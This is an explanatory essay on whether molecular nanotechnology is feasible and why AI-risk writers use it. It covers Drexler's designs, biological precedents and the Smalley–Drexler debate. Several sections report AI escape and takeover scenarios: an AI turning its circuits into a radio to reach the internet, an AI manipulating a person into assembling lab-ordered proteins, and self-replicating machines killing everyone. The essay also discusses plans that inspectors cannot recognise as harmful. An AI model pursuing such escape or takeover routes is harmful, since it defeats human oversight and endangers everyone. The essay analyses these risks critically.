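# Molecular nanotechnology and the physical limits on what a superintelligence could do

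## What molecular nanotechnology is and why it appears in arguments about superintelligence

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things in which very small machines would steer individual molecules into contact, so that each atom of the product ends up in a planned place. This differs from cutting, melting or mixing material in bulk. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler worked out the proposal in the 1980s. Nobody has yet built the kind of machine he described, and chemists and physicists have argued since the 1990s over whether anyone could.

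The dispute matters outside chemistry because the machines Drexler envisioned could build more of themselves. A device that copies itself from common materials could multiply quickly. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence therefore use building such devices as their standard example of what a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at every kind of thinking, might do before people could respond.

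### Atoms, bonds and weaker forces

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his first book, Drexler (2023) describes atoms as beads and molecules as clumps of beads that snap together. An atom is about a ten-thousandth the size of a bacterium. The snaps are covalent bonds, in which two atoms share electrons. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes more than a hundred times the energy that a molecule typically picks up from heat at room temperature. Molecules that share no electrons also attract each other, but much more weakly. A hydrogen bond forms when a hydrogen atom with a slight positive charge sits next to a slightly negative atom, often on a neighbouring molecule. Van der Waals forces weakly attract any two surfaces that come close enough. Heat easily shakes one such contact loose, but many together can hold.

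Living cells depend on both kinds of force. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Covalent bonds link the amino acids, and weak forces fold the chain into a working shape. The ribosome, the machine in every cell that makes proteins, adds amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Finished proteins drift until they bump into partners that fit. Molecular biologists have made working T4 viruses this way, by mixing the parts in a test tube. Relying on weak forces makes protein machines fragile, and Drexler notes that they stop when they dry out, freeze in the cold and cook in the heat.

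Chemists also rely on random collisions between molecules, though they choose the ingredients, temperature and solvent. Suppose a chemist wants to replace just one of a hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a large molecule. Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because small molecules in a liquid rarely react at only the chosen site. Drexler's proposal is meant to solve this problem.

### The machines in the proposal

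The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes molecular nanotechnology, describes the key concept as positional control. A machine would grip a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on the workpiece and press it there until a bond forms. This process, called mechanosynthesis, differs from ordinary chemistry in two ways. Position determines which site reacts, and the push can supply energy to a reaction that would not otherwise occur, as Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They also cite the physicist Mark Gubrud, who compares such a machine to a programmable catalyst. Like an enzyme, it brings the ingredients together at the site, which has the effect of an extremely high concentration there and nowhere else.

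An assembler is a molecular machine that builds other structures by mechanosynthesis, possibly including copies of itself. The nearest thing in nature is the ribosome, but a ribosome makes only one kind of bond and adds only to the end of a chain, while an assembler would make several kinds and add material anywhere on a solid three-dimensional object. Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers would build almost anything the laws of nature allow, and critics took him to mean a machine without limits. But in the same book, in a sentence Freitas and Merkle quote, he conceded that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

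A replicator is any machine or organism that copies itself from the materials and energy around it. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives the potato as a familiar example. A potato contains tens of thousands of genes and proteins and a great deal of molecular machinery, yet it costs next to nothing because it can make more potatoes from soil, water, air and sunlight. An assembler that could copy itself would make manufactured goods cheap for the same reason.

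But replication does not require free-roaming devices. In a nanofactory, a fixed and enclosed plant, each machine would do one job and none could copy itself alone. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, the machines together could make every part of every machine in the plant, and so enlarge the plant or build a second one. Drexler described to the charity evaluator GiveWell a version that would sit on a desk and turn simple feedstock molecules into objects defined by a data file, much as a 3D printer does. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler had by then come to prefer the term "atomically precise manufacturing", and he regarded his analysis of the factory as more certain than his earlier analysis of small mobile assemblers. The word "nanotechnology" alone is too broad, because the United States government's definition covers all work on matter between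 roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and most of that work has nothing to do with assemblers.

The last term is diamondoid. To a chemist, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms are arranged as they are in diamond. In the nanotechnology literature, the word covers any stiff, strongly bonded material like diamond. Stiffness matters because heat keeps every part of a molecular machine in motion, and a floppy arm would move too much to hit one atom without hitting its neighbour.

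### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

Popular histories of nanotechnology start with the physicist Richard Feynman, who gave an after-dinner talk to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. The printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman 1960), describes using large machines to build smaller ones. An operator would use a set of quarter-size mechanical hands to make tools and further hands a quarter of that size, and so on, with ten new sets at each step. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would use less than 2 per cent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman expected van der Waals attraction to make small parts stick together, so that a nut would be hard to get off its bolt. But he could find nothing in the principles of physics that ruled out placing atoms one by one, provided the arrangement was chemically stable.

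Feynman's lecture probably did less to start the field than its fame suggests. Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* points out that Feynman never used the word "nanotechnology" and that the lecture went almost unmentioned in the scientific literature until the 1980s.

Drexler's paper *Molecular Engineering* (1981), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, starts instead from molecules that already do mechanical work. He argued that once chemists could design proteins, they could use them to build molecular machinery, which could position reactive groups with atomic precision. He reasoned that a tool could stay on target because, in typical structures, heat moves atoms by only a modest fraction of the distance between neighboring atoms.

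*Engines of Creation* brought the idea to the general public in 1986. It proposed building protein machines first, then using them to build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or diamond. Drexler admitted that biochemists could not yet predict how a long protein chain would fold. He thought this was less of an obstacle for engineers, who could choose chains that fold predictably and would not need to explain the ones that evolution produced. He answered the worry that heat would make molecular machines unreliable by pointing to living cells, some of which copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations, partly because enzymes proofread the copy. He concluded that assemblers were definitely feasible. *Nanosystems* (Drexler, 1992) then set out the physics and the machine designs for technical readers.

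The book did not settle whether the technology was feasible even in principle. When GiveWell reviewed the subject in June 2015, after interviewing Drexler and more skeptical scientists, its staff found no scientific consensus on the question and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

### Why the example attracts writers on AI

Much of the relevant writing on AI comes from Arbital, an online encyclopaedia. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, wrote many of its entries. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists molecular nanotechnology among the "pivotal material capabilities", meaning those that could give an AI a decisive advantage in the physical world whatever its other abilities. The list also includes strong mastery of biology and infrastructure that quickly copies itself. Ordinary factories that build factories might qualify, given enough lead time.

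On this account, the molecular version stands apart because very small parts complete their movements in very short times, and because atoms, the parts it builds with, are already abundant and perfectly made. Feynman had similarly observed that if a machine is only a hundred atoms high, getting its height right to within half a per cent makes it exactly the same height as the next one.

The example also appears in a less technical role. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game in the real world, where moves on the board are not the only options. A player might annoy the opponent, bribe the referee, or switch pieces while nobody is looking. Near the end of the list, an AI uses its own circuits as a radio, gets onto the internet and builds a smarter agent there, which develops molecular nanotechnology and rearranges the world to look as if the game had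 been won. The main point is that the list has no natural end, and nanotechnology is just one entry on it.

### Cognitive uncontainability

They call that openness cognitive uncontainability. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes an agent as uncontainable for us in some domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot sharply predict what it can and cannot do. This depends on the domain as well as the agent. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, since the novice cannot imagine every move it might play. In the wider world the novice contains it easily, knowing that it will not knock the board over.

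Superior intelligence gives no advantage in a small enough domain. Anyone who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can play perfectly, and so can draw against even a perfect player. Yudkowsky adds that this guarantee holds only within the rules of the game. A computer would have options beyond the nine squares if it could turn its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its human opponent.

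Uncontainability usually comes from greater intelligence. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could play at least as well as Deep Blue. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns this into a short proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). If a person could accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, that person would be as intelligent as it is, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. The proof applies only to predicting exact actions. A chess novice who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still be certain that its bishops will stay on their own colours.

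An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts we lack and can use them in strategies that we would not recognise as winning even if we saw them in advance. An eleventh-century householder who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over the surfaces of a room, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. The device compresses a gas so that it heats up, lets that heat escape outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand so that it turns cold. Nothing known in the eleventh century would lead anyone to expect the device in the sketch to cool a room. Inspecting plans in advance helps against an agent that is merely more inventive than we are, but an inspector could read a strongly uncontainable agent's winning plan and pass it as harmless.

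### Arguments for and against the strong form

Yampolskiy quotes the main arguments on both sides. One argument in favour starts from domains that are rich and only partly known. The Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich if its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and if we cannot easily prove from what we know of its workings that a given outcome is unattainable. Human psychology, the usual example, is complicated and only partly understood, and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising.

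The other argument in favour is historical. People in the tenth century could not have set limits on what people in the twentieth would do, although both had the same brains, and it is fair to ask why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. But the parallel is loose, because people in the tenth century lacked the precise, well-tested theory of matter that we now have, at least for atoms under ordinary conditions, and so could not use it to work out what was impossible. The strength of the historical argument depends on how much that theory leaves out at the scale in question.

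The main argument against this is that some domains are well known and have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. The stock example is that no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. An atom is lead if its nucleus has 82 protons and gold if it has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange electrons without changing nuclei. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, defends the general method, arguing that even in a future dominated by superior AIs, people can make useful predictions by ruling out what the laws of physics forbid.

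CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reports that lead nuclei in the Large Hadron Collider, passing close to one another at nearly the speed of light, sometimes lose three protons and become gold. Between 2015 and 2018, the collider's four main experiments produced about 86 billion gold nuclei, which together weighed about 29 trillionths of a gram and each lasted a tiny fraction of a second. Chemistry still cannot turn lead into gold, but the collider did it through a branch of physics unknown to the alchemists. Anyone who proposes a limit on what a superintelligence can achieve has to ask whether it rules out the outcome or only one way of reaching it.

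Molecular nanotechnology is a good test case because it lies between tic-tac-toe and human psychology. We know a lot about the physics of atoms and bonds, but there are far too many possible machines for anyone to search through them all. If physics rules out nanotechnology, the most cited of a superintelligence's supposed options, that might show that its options are bounded, or it might only remove one of them.

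### Permitted, workable, reachable

Arguments about nanotechnology often go wrong because "possible" can mean three things.

Something is *permitted* if no law of physics forbids it. A road tunnel under the Atlantic is permitted, although no engineer has produced a complete design that would stand up, stay dry and have breathable air. Feynman said explicitly that his claims were about what is permitted, and contrasted them with anti-gravity, which could work only if the laws of physics are not what we think.

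Something is *workable* if some complete design for it would function. Charles Babbage designed mechanical calculating machines in nineteenth-century England but never finished a full-sized one. Drexler blames constant redesign, the difficulty of making accurate parts, and critics concerned about spending. In 1991 the Science Museum in London built one of the machines, Difference Engine No. 2, from Babbage's drawings. It calculated correctly, so the design had been workable for more than a century before anyone built the machine.

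Something is *reachable* if people can build it within a stated time, starting with the tools they have now. A kitchen extension, for example, is reachable by the autumn. The time has to be stated because the word means little without it.

Each level needs its own kind of evidence, and success at one does not show that the next is achievable. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a student's chapter-by-chapter check of Drexler's calculations, Rintamaki (2024) observes that the theory behind rockets and computers came decades before practical versions of either. A long delay is therefore no proof that a technology cannot work, though it is also no evidence that it will, since ideas that fail also stay unbuilt.

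Intelligence matters differently at each of the three levels. A superintelligence could not make a machine work if physical law forbids it. It might find a workable design that human engineers had missed, or a shorter route to building it. But the first steps of that route would depend on the materials, instruments and laboratories available at the start, and on how fast those instruments and laboratories can work.

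## The case that physics leaves far more open than biology has used

Drexler wrote *Nanosystems* to work out what molecular machines could do if somebody built them. Nobody in 1992 knew what the best possible machine would look like, so he looked for machines whose performance he could calculate. If one of them would work, the physical limit on performance must be at least that high. Supporters add that cells already run on molecular machines, and that there are reasons evolution would have missed better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combine the two arguments in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

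### Designing things nobody can build yet

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, and his standard precedent is the rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reprints a passage in which he uses this example. Early in the twentieth century, nobody could manufacture a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the weight and strength of a large aluminium structure. That knowledge was enough to convince those who studied the matter that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit.

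In an appendix to *Nanosystems*, Drexler sets out rules for which devices he will consider. Chris Phoenix quotes the main ones in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. Drexler rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics, as every physicist would. He also rejects any device that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models, although stronger ones may exist. He intends the remaining designs "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices."

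A lower bound on the maximum speed of computation is much easier to establish than an upper bound, which requires ruling out every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. A lower bound needs only one working design, however bulky or wasteful. But the whole design has to work, including the parts nobody has drawn in detail.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler gives atomic detail only for some small parts, such as bearings. For larger ones he uses what he calls a bounded continuum model, which treats a part as a block of uniform material with a known stiffness and density and makes allowances at its surface. He also keeps the designs separate from the question of how to build them, so a reader can reject his route to building the machines and still accept the designs. The last part of the book describes that route, working backwards from a finished factory, through simpler machines,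 to chemistry that people could already do.

### A computer made of sliding rods

One of the designs is a computer with no electronics. Robert Freitas, who designs medical nanomachines on paper, describes it in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas 1999). Rods about a nanometre wide slide back and forth, and each has knobs along its length. Where two rods cross at right angles, a knob on the first can block the second, so the first rod's position determines whether the second can move. These positions can represent 0 and 1. Rods arranged this way can form a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates alone.

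The memory stores each bit as a ball on one side or the other of a barrier. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, lets the ball wander, and then pushes it to the 0 side. Thermodynamics requires the push to use at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 zeptojoules, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sliding a logic rod need not erase anything, so it can use much less energy. Drexler estimates 0.013 zeptojoules per gate per cycle.

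His benchmark machine has a million gates, 100,000 logic rods and 10,000 registers, in a cube 400 nanometres on a side. It performs about a billion operations a second and uses about 60 nanowatts. These figures are consistent. If every register erases one bit in each cycle, the registers use roughly 30 nanowatts and the gates another 13, which leaves some power for the rest of the machine.

Heat is the harder problem. A cubic centimetre packed solid with these computers would give off nearly a megawatt. *Nanosystems* opens with a list of capabilities that Drexler thinks achievable, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reproduces in its copy of the 2015 review. One is removing about 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre by pumping coolant through finely branching pipes. At that rate of cooling, computers could fill only about a tenth of the space. Together they would still carry out more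 than 10²¹ instructions a second, which agrees with another item on the list.

Rods are a poor way to build a fast computer. A push travels along a diamond rod at the speed of sound in diamond, about 10 kilometres a second, while electrical signals can approach the speed of light. Freitas estimates that electronic devices of the same size might switch a thousand to ten thousand times faster. But sliding rods are easier to model than electrons in very small circuits, and establishing a lower bound requires a machine that its designer can analyse. In 1996 Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a more ambitious kind of computer. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the heat per operation that Drexler and Merkle calculated was one ten-thousandth of the figure in *Nanosystems*, although their assumptions were less cautious.

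### The arm and the factory

A stubby telescopic arm would do the building. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes it as about 35 nanometres wide, up to 100 nanometres long, and made of about 4 million atoms. A channel up the middle brings fresh tools to the tip.

The arm is thick to make it stiff. Heat typically displaces a springy object by the square root of *kT*/*s*, where *kT* is the thermal energy and *s* is the object's stiffness. The arm's stiffness is 25 nanonewtons per nanometre, so at room temperature its tip would typically stray by about 0.013 nanometres. That is less than a tenth of the 0.154 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. The calculation leaves out any flexibility in the tool or the workpiece, which a critic would want included. But it answers the simple objection that a molecular arm must shake too much to hit one atom.

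Many such arms would work along conveyor belts, with simpler fixed machines feeding them. In the version Freitas and Merkle describe, small organic molecules enter at one end and pass through ten stages, each of which joins the blocks from the previous stage into larger ones. The system weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of product in about an hour, so it could copy itself in that time if it could make all its own parts. An hour is long compared with the four seconds an arm would need to handle its own weight if it added a million atoms a second.

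Even people who find no mistake in such figures disagree about how far to trust them. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the proposal at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of its report, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. It still declined to rely on them, because it thought nobody could yet predict the speed, error rates, efficiency or range of reactions that such factories would eventually achieve. It also found the work hard to evaluate because it fits neither conventional science, which looks for new knowledge, nor conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build more or less at once.

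Phoenix thinks scientists should check the proposal's calculations for specific errors and, if they find none, say "I don't know" and let engineers try. That standard is fair for a claim about the stiffness of a rod, but less fair for a factory whose parts are mostly blocks of uniform material, because critics have few places to look for errors in a design with so little detail. Safety margins protect a designer who gets a number wrong by a factor of ten, but not one who overlooks a chemical reaction that ruins the part.

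A conservative assumption can also mislead when someone reuses it. Drexler conservatively assumed that a single radiation hit would disable a whole molecular system. Freitas used the same assumption to calculate the fastest rate at which replicators could spread, so he gave them heavy shielding. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the assumption was false. It did no harm in Drexler's work, where it only lowered a lower bound on what the machines could do, but it made Freitas's maximum too low.

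The reviewers who read the book with some sympathy judged it favourably, with reservations. The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler*, thought little in it was likely to be very wrong. Rintamaki found that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests. He also thought the 4-million-atom arm was poorly understood and unlikely to be the first one anyone builds.

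### What cells already prove

The argument from biology doesn't depend on such calculations, because cells already contain molecular machines. In nerve cells, a protein called kinesin carries cargo by walking along fibres. It takes up to 200 steps a second, holding on with one foot while the other swings forward. ATP synthase, which makes the cell's fuel, has a rotor that is turned by protons flowing through the enzyme, much as a stream turns a water wheel.

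Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the examples of algae and ribosomes. An alga can be about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) wide. It runs on sunlight and copies itself, and many strains double their numbers in ten to twenty hours. Its ribosomes, which build proteins from RNA instructions, are much the same as those in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines, so the variety of living things comes almost entirely from the instructions. The proteins that ribosomes make can also build structures out of other materials. Bone, for example, is largely mineral, and the body builds it with proteins that gather calcium and phosphorus and put them in place.

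Critics of Drexler accept that molecular machines are possible. The physicist Richard Jones, one of the most persistent, writes in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that people will be able to make working machines on the scale of single molecules, and that cell biology supplies many examples. Cells show that physics permits such machines when they are made of protein and work in water, so the open question is how much better a molecular machine could be than the ones in cells.

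Feynman used biology in this way in 1959. He allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that all the books in the world would fit into a speck of dust. He could be confident that 100 atoms were enough because DNA uses about 50 per bit.

### Why evolution would miss better machines

Evolution's failure to produce stiff, diamond-like machines is arguably only weak evidence that they cannot exist. Life has had more than three billion years to improve its machinery, so if such machines worked better than proteins, some organism should perhaps have them by now. But evolution is a slow and restricted way of searching, and it could have missed them.

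The slowness follows from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its carrier's reproductive success by a small fraction *s* in a population of *N*, it has about a 2*s* chance of eventually spreading to everybody, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations when it happens. For an advantage of 3 per cent, which is large for a mutation, and a population of 100,000, Yudkowsky and Soares get a 6 per cent chance and 768 generations. (They give 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but that figure is for an advantage of 1 per cent. At 3 per cent the formula gives 921.) Most beneficial mutations are therefore lost by chance, and the rest take hundreds of generations to spread.

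The restriction on which changes evolution can keep matters more. A change has to help at once, in the body where it first appears. If a new mechanism needs five gene variants together, and a tenth of the population carries each, then one individual in 100,000 will have all five, and sexual reproduction will break up the combination in the next generation. Unlike a lineage, which has to survive every intermediate step, an engineer can throw away a half-built machine and start again.

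Living things show the limits of evolving in small steps. The nerve that works a giraffe's larynx is about fifteen feet long because it runs from the brain down the neck, loops around the main artery near the heart, and climbs back up to the throat. In the giraffe's fish ancestors, the same nerve ran straight from the brain to the gills. As necks grew longer, extending the nerve slightly each time was easier than rerouting it. Freely rotating parts, which are common in engineering, seem to have evolved just three times, in ATP synthase and in the whip-like propellers of bacteria and of archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. A molecular arm that places atoms would be out of evolution's reach because it does nothing useful until it is complete.

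Protein as a building material fits the same pattern. Separating two bonded carbon atoms takes about half an attojoule (500 zeptojoules). The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker, and by some measures hundreds or thousands of times weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this weakness made proteins evolvable, because a random change in the chain often yields a slightly different protein that still does roughly the same job and occasionally does it better. A change to a rigid cage of strong bonds would be less likely to produce anything useful. Organisms do use denser networks of strong bonds in materials such as wood and fingernails, but they needed special chemistry to make them.

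On this account, cells use weak materials because evolution could work with them, and a designer could choose others. Jones and other critics argue that cells use soft materials because they are well suited to heat and water at this scale.

The argument removes an objection, but it gives no evidence that the stiff machines would work. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares turn to human engineering. Aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than the strongest birds can, at more than ten times the speed of the fastest birds. Transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons fire. These are real improvements on biology, but in each case the machine lacks an ability that the organism has. A bird grows from an egg and feeds itself, while an airliner needs mines, refineries and thousands of suppliers. No human technology is yet better than a cell at copying itself from surrounding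 materials, and the AI argument depends on that ability.

### An artificial red blood cell

Freitas tried to measure the gap between what red blood cells do and what physics allows. In 1998 he published a design for an artificial red blood cell, the respirocyte, though he knew that nobody could build one. He described the design for general readers in *Respirocytes* (Freitas 2002).

The device is a hollow sphere one micron across, with separate tanks for oxygen, carbon dioxide and water ballast. It stores gas at up to 1,000 atmospheres. Freitas takes 100,000 atmospheres as a cautious working stress for flawless diamond or sapphire, and so claims a hundredfold safety margin.

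That claim is too generous, because the stress in a tank's wall is higher than the pressure of the gas inside. In a thin sphere, the stress equals the gas pressure times the radius, divided by twice the wall's thickness. The respirocyte contains 18 billion structural atoms. If all of them went into one outer shell of diamond, the shell would be about 32 nanometres thick, and the stress in it would be nearly eight times the gas pressure. The tank would still hold, with a margin of about 13. Smaller tanks inside the sphere would raise that margin somewhat, and the working stress is only a fifth of the strength that *Nanosystems* expects of large diamond-like parts.

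A cubic centimetre of simple pressurised tanks would supply a body with oxygen for only two minutes, and would not remove the carbon dioxide building up in the blood. Freitas therefore added pumps that Drexler had designed. Each is a wheel with pockets around its rim, shaped to hold one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up an oxygen molecule on one side, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule out on the other side. In the lungs the pumps load oxygen and unload carbon dioxide, and elsewhere in the body they do the reverse. Glucose from the blood supplies the power. A small computer reads the sensors and receives instructions from a doctor as pulses of sound.

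Freitas calculated that respirocytes would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red cells. That figure looks low, because a red cell gives up only about a quarter of the oxygen it carries, while a respirocyte could release all of it. By his count, less than 3 cubic centimetres of respirocytes would match the working capacity of the roughly two and a half litres of red cells in a man's body, a ratio of nearly 900 by volume. With the largest dose he considered safe, about half a litre of devices, a person at rest could go 3.8 hours without breathing.

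The case for the tank is much firmer than the case for the rest of the device. Gas at 1,000 atmospheres is far denser than the oxygen in blood, and diamond is strong, so a diamond tank of this size could hold the gas. Chemists can check both facts today. The pumps, the powerplant and the computer depend on parts that nobody has made, and a paper design can easily overlook how trillions of devices would behave together. For example, Freitas finds that if all twelve powerplants in one device jammed on, the warming would be too small to matter. But the largest dose contains 954 trillion devices. If they all jammed together, they would give off about 7 kilowatts until the glucose ran out, roughly 70 times what a resting body produces.

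Yudkowsky and Soares think the design might well fail as drawn and is very probably not the best available, and they do not defend it in detail. They claim that *some* replacement for red cells could carry oxygen hundreds of times better, since a thousand failed designs do not matter if one succeeds. The physics of the tank supports that claim as far as storage goes, but it does not provide a complete working device or show how to make one.

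### How Yudkowsky came to use the argument

Yudkowsky was cautious at first. In an early post, *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, he described the possibility of diamondoid nanosystems as "merely a best guess". He wrote that it rested on abstract and fallible reasoning from accepted science, and that a hidden flaw might make it wrong. But he objected to the view that it must be pseudoscience because nobody had yet seen such a machine.

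By 2008 he regularly used nanotechnology in his arguments about AI. In a debate with Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* late that year, he argued that a single AI project could rapidly outgrow everyone else, while Hanson argued that progress would stay spread across many firms and countries. Nanotechnology matters to that disagreement because a project normally depends on the wider economy for its chips, power and machinery, and would depend on it much less if it owned a factory that could copy itself.

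"Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a book chapter Yudkowsky published the same year, illustrates how a fast mind might gain its own means of acting on the physical world. In his example, an AI learns to predict how proteins fold. It designs proteins that will assemble into a simple machine, orders them from commercial laboratories, and gets a person to combine them. The machine works in water and, like a ribosome, follows instructions from outside. It builds a better machine, which builds a better one, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky suggested that the process could conceivably take about a week.

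In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky uses the same route for a different purpose, as his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone if nothing in its goals held it back. The proteins form a first factory, the factory builds tougher machines of diamondoid, and these multiply and kill everyone before anybody can respond. By calling this a lower bound, Yudkowsky means that the AI would have this option or a better one, not that it would choose this one, so finding a fault in the story does not show that people would be safe. He also notes that sceptics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict protein folding, and that he heard this objection less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem in 2020.

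Yudkowsky and Soares are more guarded in the 2025 supplement. They say that early superhuman AIs could not necessarily build a technology just because it is possible in principle. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because they think the problem mostly takes thinking and expect the testing to be fairly short. They also leave nanotechnology out of the book's takeover story and say that their case does not need it.

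The phrase "lower bound" means something different in "AGI Ruin" than it does in *Nanosystems*. Drexler's lower bound is on how good physically possible devices can be, while Yudkowsky's is on what a superintelligence could do. The second follows from the first only if the superintelligence could build these devices starting from present-day laboratories, and soon enough to matter. Drexler's conservative assumptions make the devices easier to analyse, but they don't make the claim about building them any safer, because a design with modest performance can still be extremely hard to build.

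The argument therefore depends heavily on the route from proteins. The first step is the most secure, since ribosomes will make almost any specified chain of amino acids. In the next step, the new proteins would grip and move molecules that are not amino acids, as the proteins that build bone already do to some extent, and use them to make harder parts. Drexler's plan in *Nanosystems* keeps the order he proposed in 1986, with soft machines before hard ones, and puts the diamondoid stage in a sealed, unreactive environment. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas and Merkle founded, justifies the change of material by arguing that factories made of DNA or protein could never make products as strong and stiff as diamondoid. Jones accepts that soft machines are possible, but he told the reviewers whose findings Open Philanthropy published that he doubted whether anyone could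 get from them to hard ones.

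## Smalley's case that chemistry forbids assemblers, and Drexler's reply

The chemist Richard Smalley, of Rice University, went further than Jones and argued that chemistry rules out assemblers. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, molecules in which carbon atoms form a closed cage. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology, and he became a leading advocate of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the United States government's research programme.

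Smalley made his case in a magazine article in September 2001, and Drexler answered it with an open letter in April 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), published in *Chemical & Engineering News*, includes that letter, a reply from Smalley, a second letter from Drexler, and a final letter from Smalley.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

According to the subtitle of Smalley's Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Drexler's robots will "never" arrive. Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied the main passages to an online mailing list. Smalley pictured a robot arm that adds single atoms to a structure, perhaps a billion every second. The electrons that bind an atom in place respond to the position and identity of every other atom nearby. Inserting one atom therefore disturbs its neighbours,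 and Smalley concluded that the robot would have to control those as well.

Smalley argued that if the robot had an extra arm for each neighbouring atom, the arms' fingers would not all fit, because they are made of atoms and the reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across. He called this the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which the atoms of a finger would bond to the atom they carried, so the arm often could not release it in the right spot.

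Smalley had put numbers on the argument in a 1997 *Los Angeles Times* interview with Pescovitz, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said that some 10 or 20 atoms matter in a typical reaction, and that each can move in three directions. Twenty atoms therefore have 60 degrees of freedom, and Smalley said a builder has to control all of them.

The article presents both problems as fundamental and unavoidable, which makes them claims about physical law. Some of the premises are close to law: fingers cannot be smaller than atoms, and electrons respond to everything nearby. The weak step is the idea that each atom near a reaction needs its own manipulator. A chemist who heats two reagents in a flask holds none of their atoms, yet many such reactions give almost entirely one product. The atoms' existing bonds restrict where they can go, and most conceivable rearrangements need too much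 energy to happen.

Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a surface can hold one while a single tip brings up the other. If even one tip proved too bulky, chemists could make blocks of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods and have the machine join the blocks, which offer more room to grip. The ribosome does roughly this when it joins ready-made amino acids. Smalley later objected that bigger blocks contain more atoms and so need more fingers, but he was again assuming that every atom needs its own finger.

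Smalley's conclusion about sticky fingers is stronger than his premise. He wrote that release would "often" be impossible, then concluded that nobody could avoid the problem. Whether a tool releases its load depends on how strongly it holds the load compared with the workpiece, and on whether the machine can weaken the tool's hold at the right moment, so the answer can differ for every pairing of tool and workpiece.

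Ralph Merkle and Stephen Walch had calculated one such release in 1998. As the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes it, the tool carries a reactive carbon atom on a double bond. The machine moves the carbon into a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, along a path with no energy barrier. It then twists the tool by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half, leaving the carbon behind. The calculation covered only one reaction, but it showed that stickiness need not rule out every design. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports that experimenters have since built carbon structures on silicon by mechanical means.

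### The open letter

Drexler sent his open letter to Smalley and to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He wrote that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. Since 1981 he had proposed bringing whole reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do without any "Smalley fingers". He and seven colleagues had already made this reply in 2001. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, and suggested that Smalley did so because nobody had found a valid criticism.

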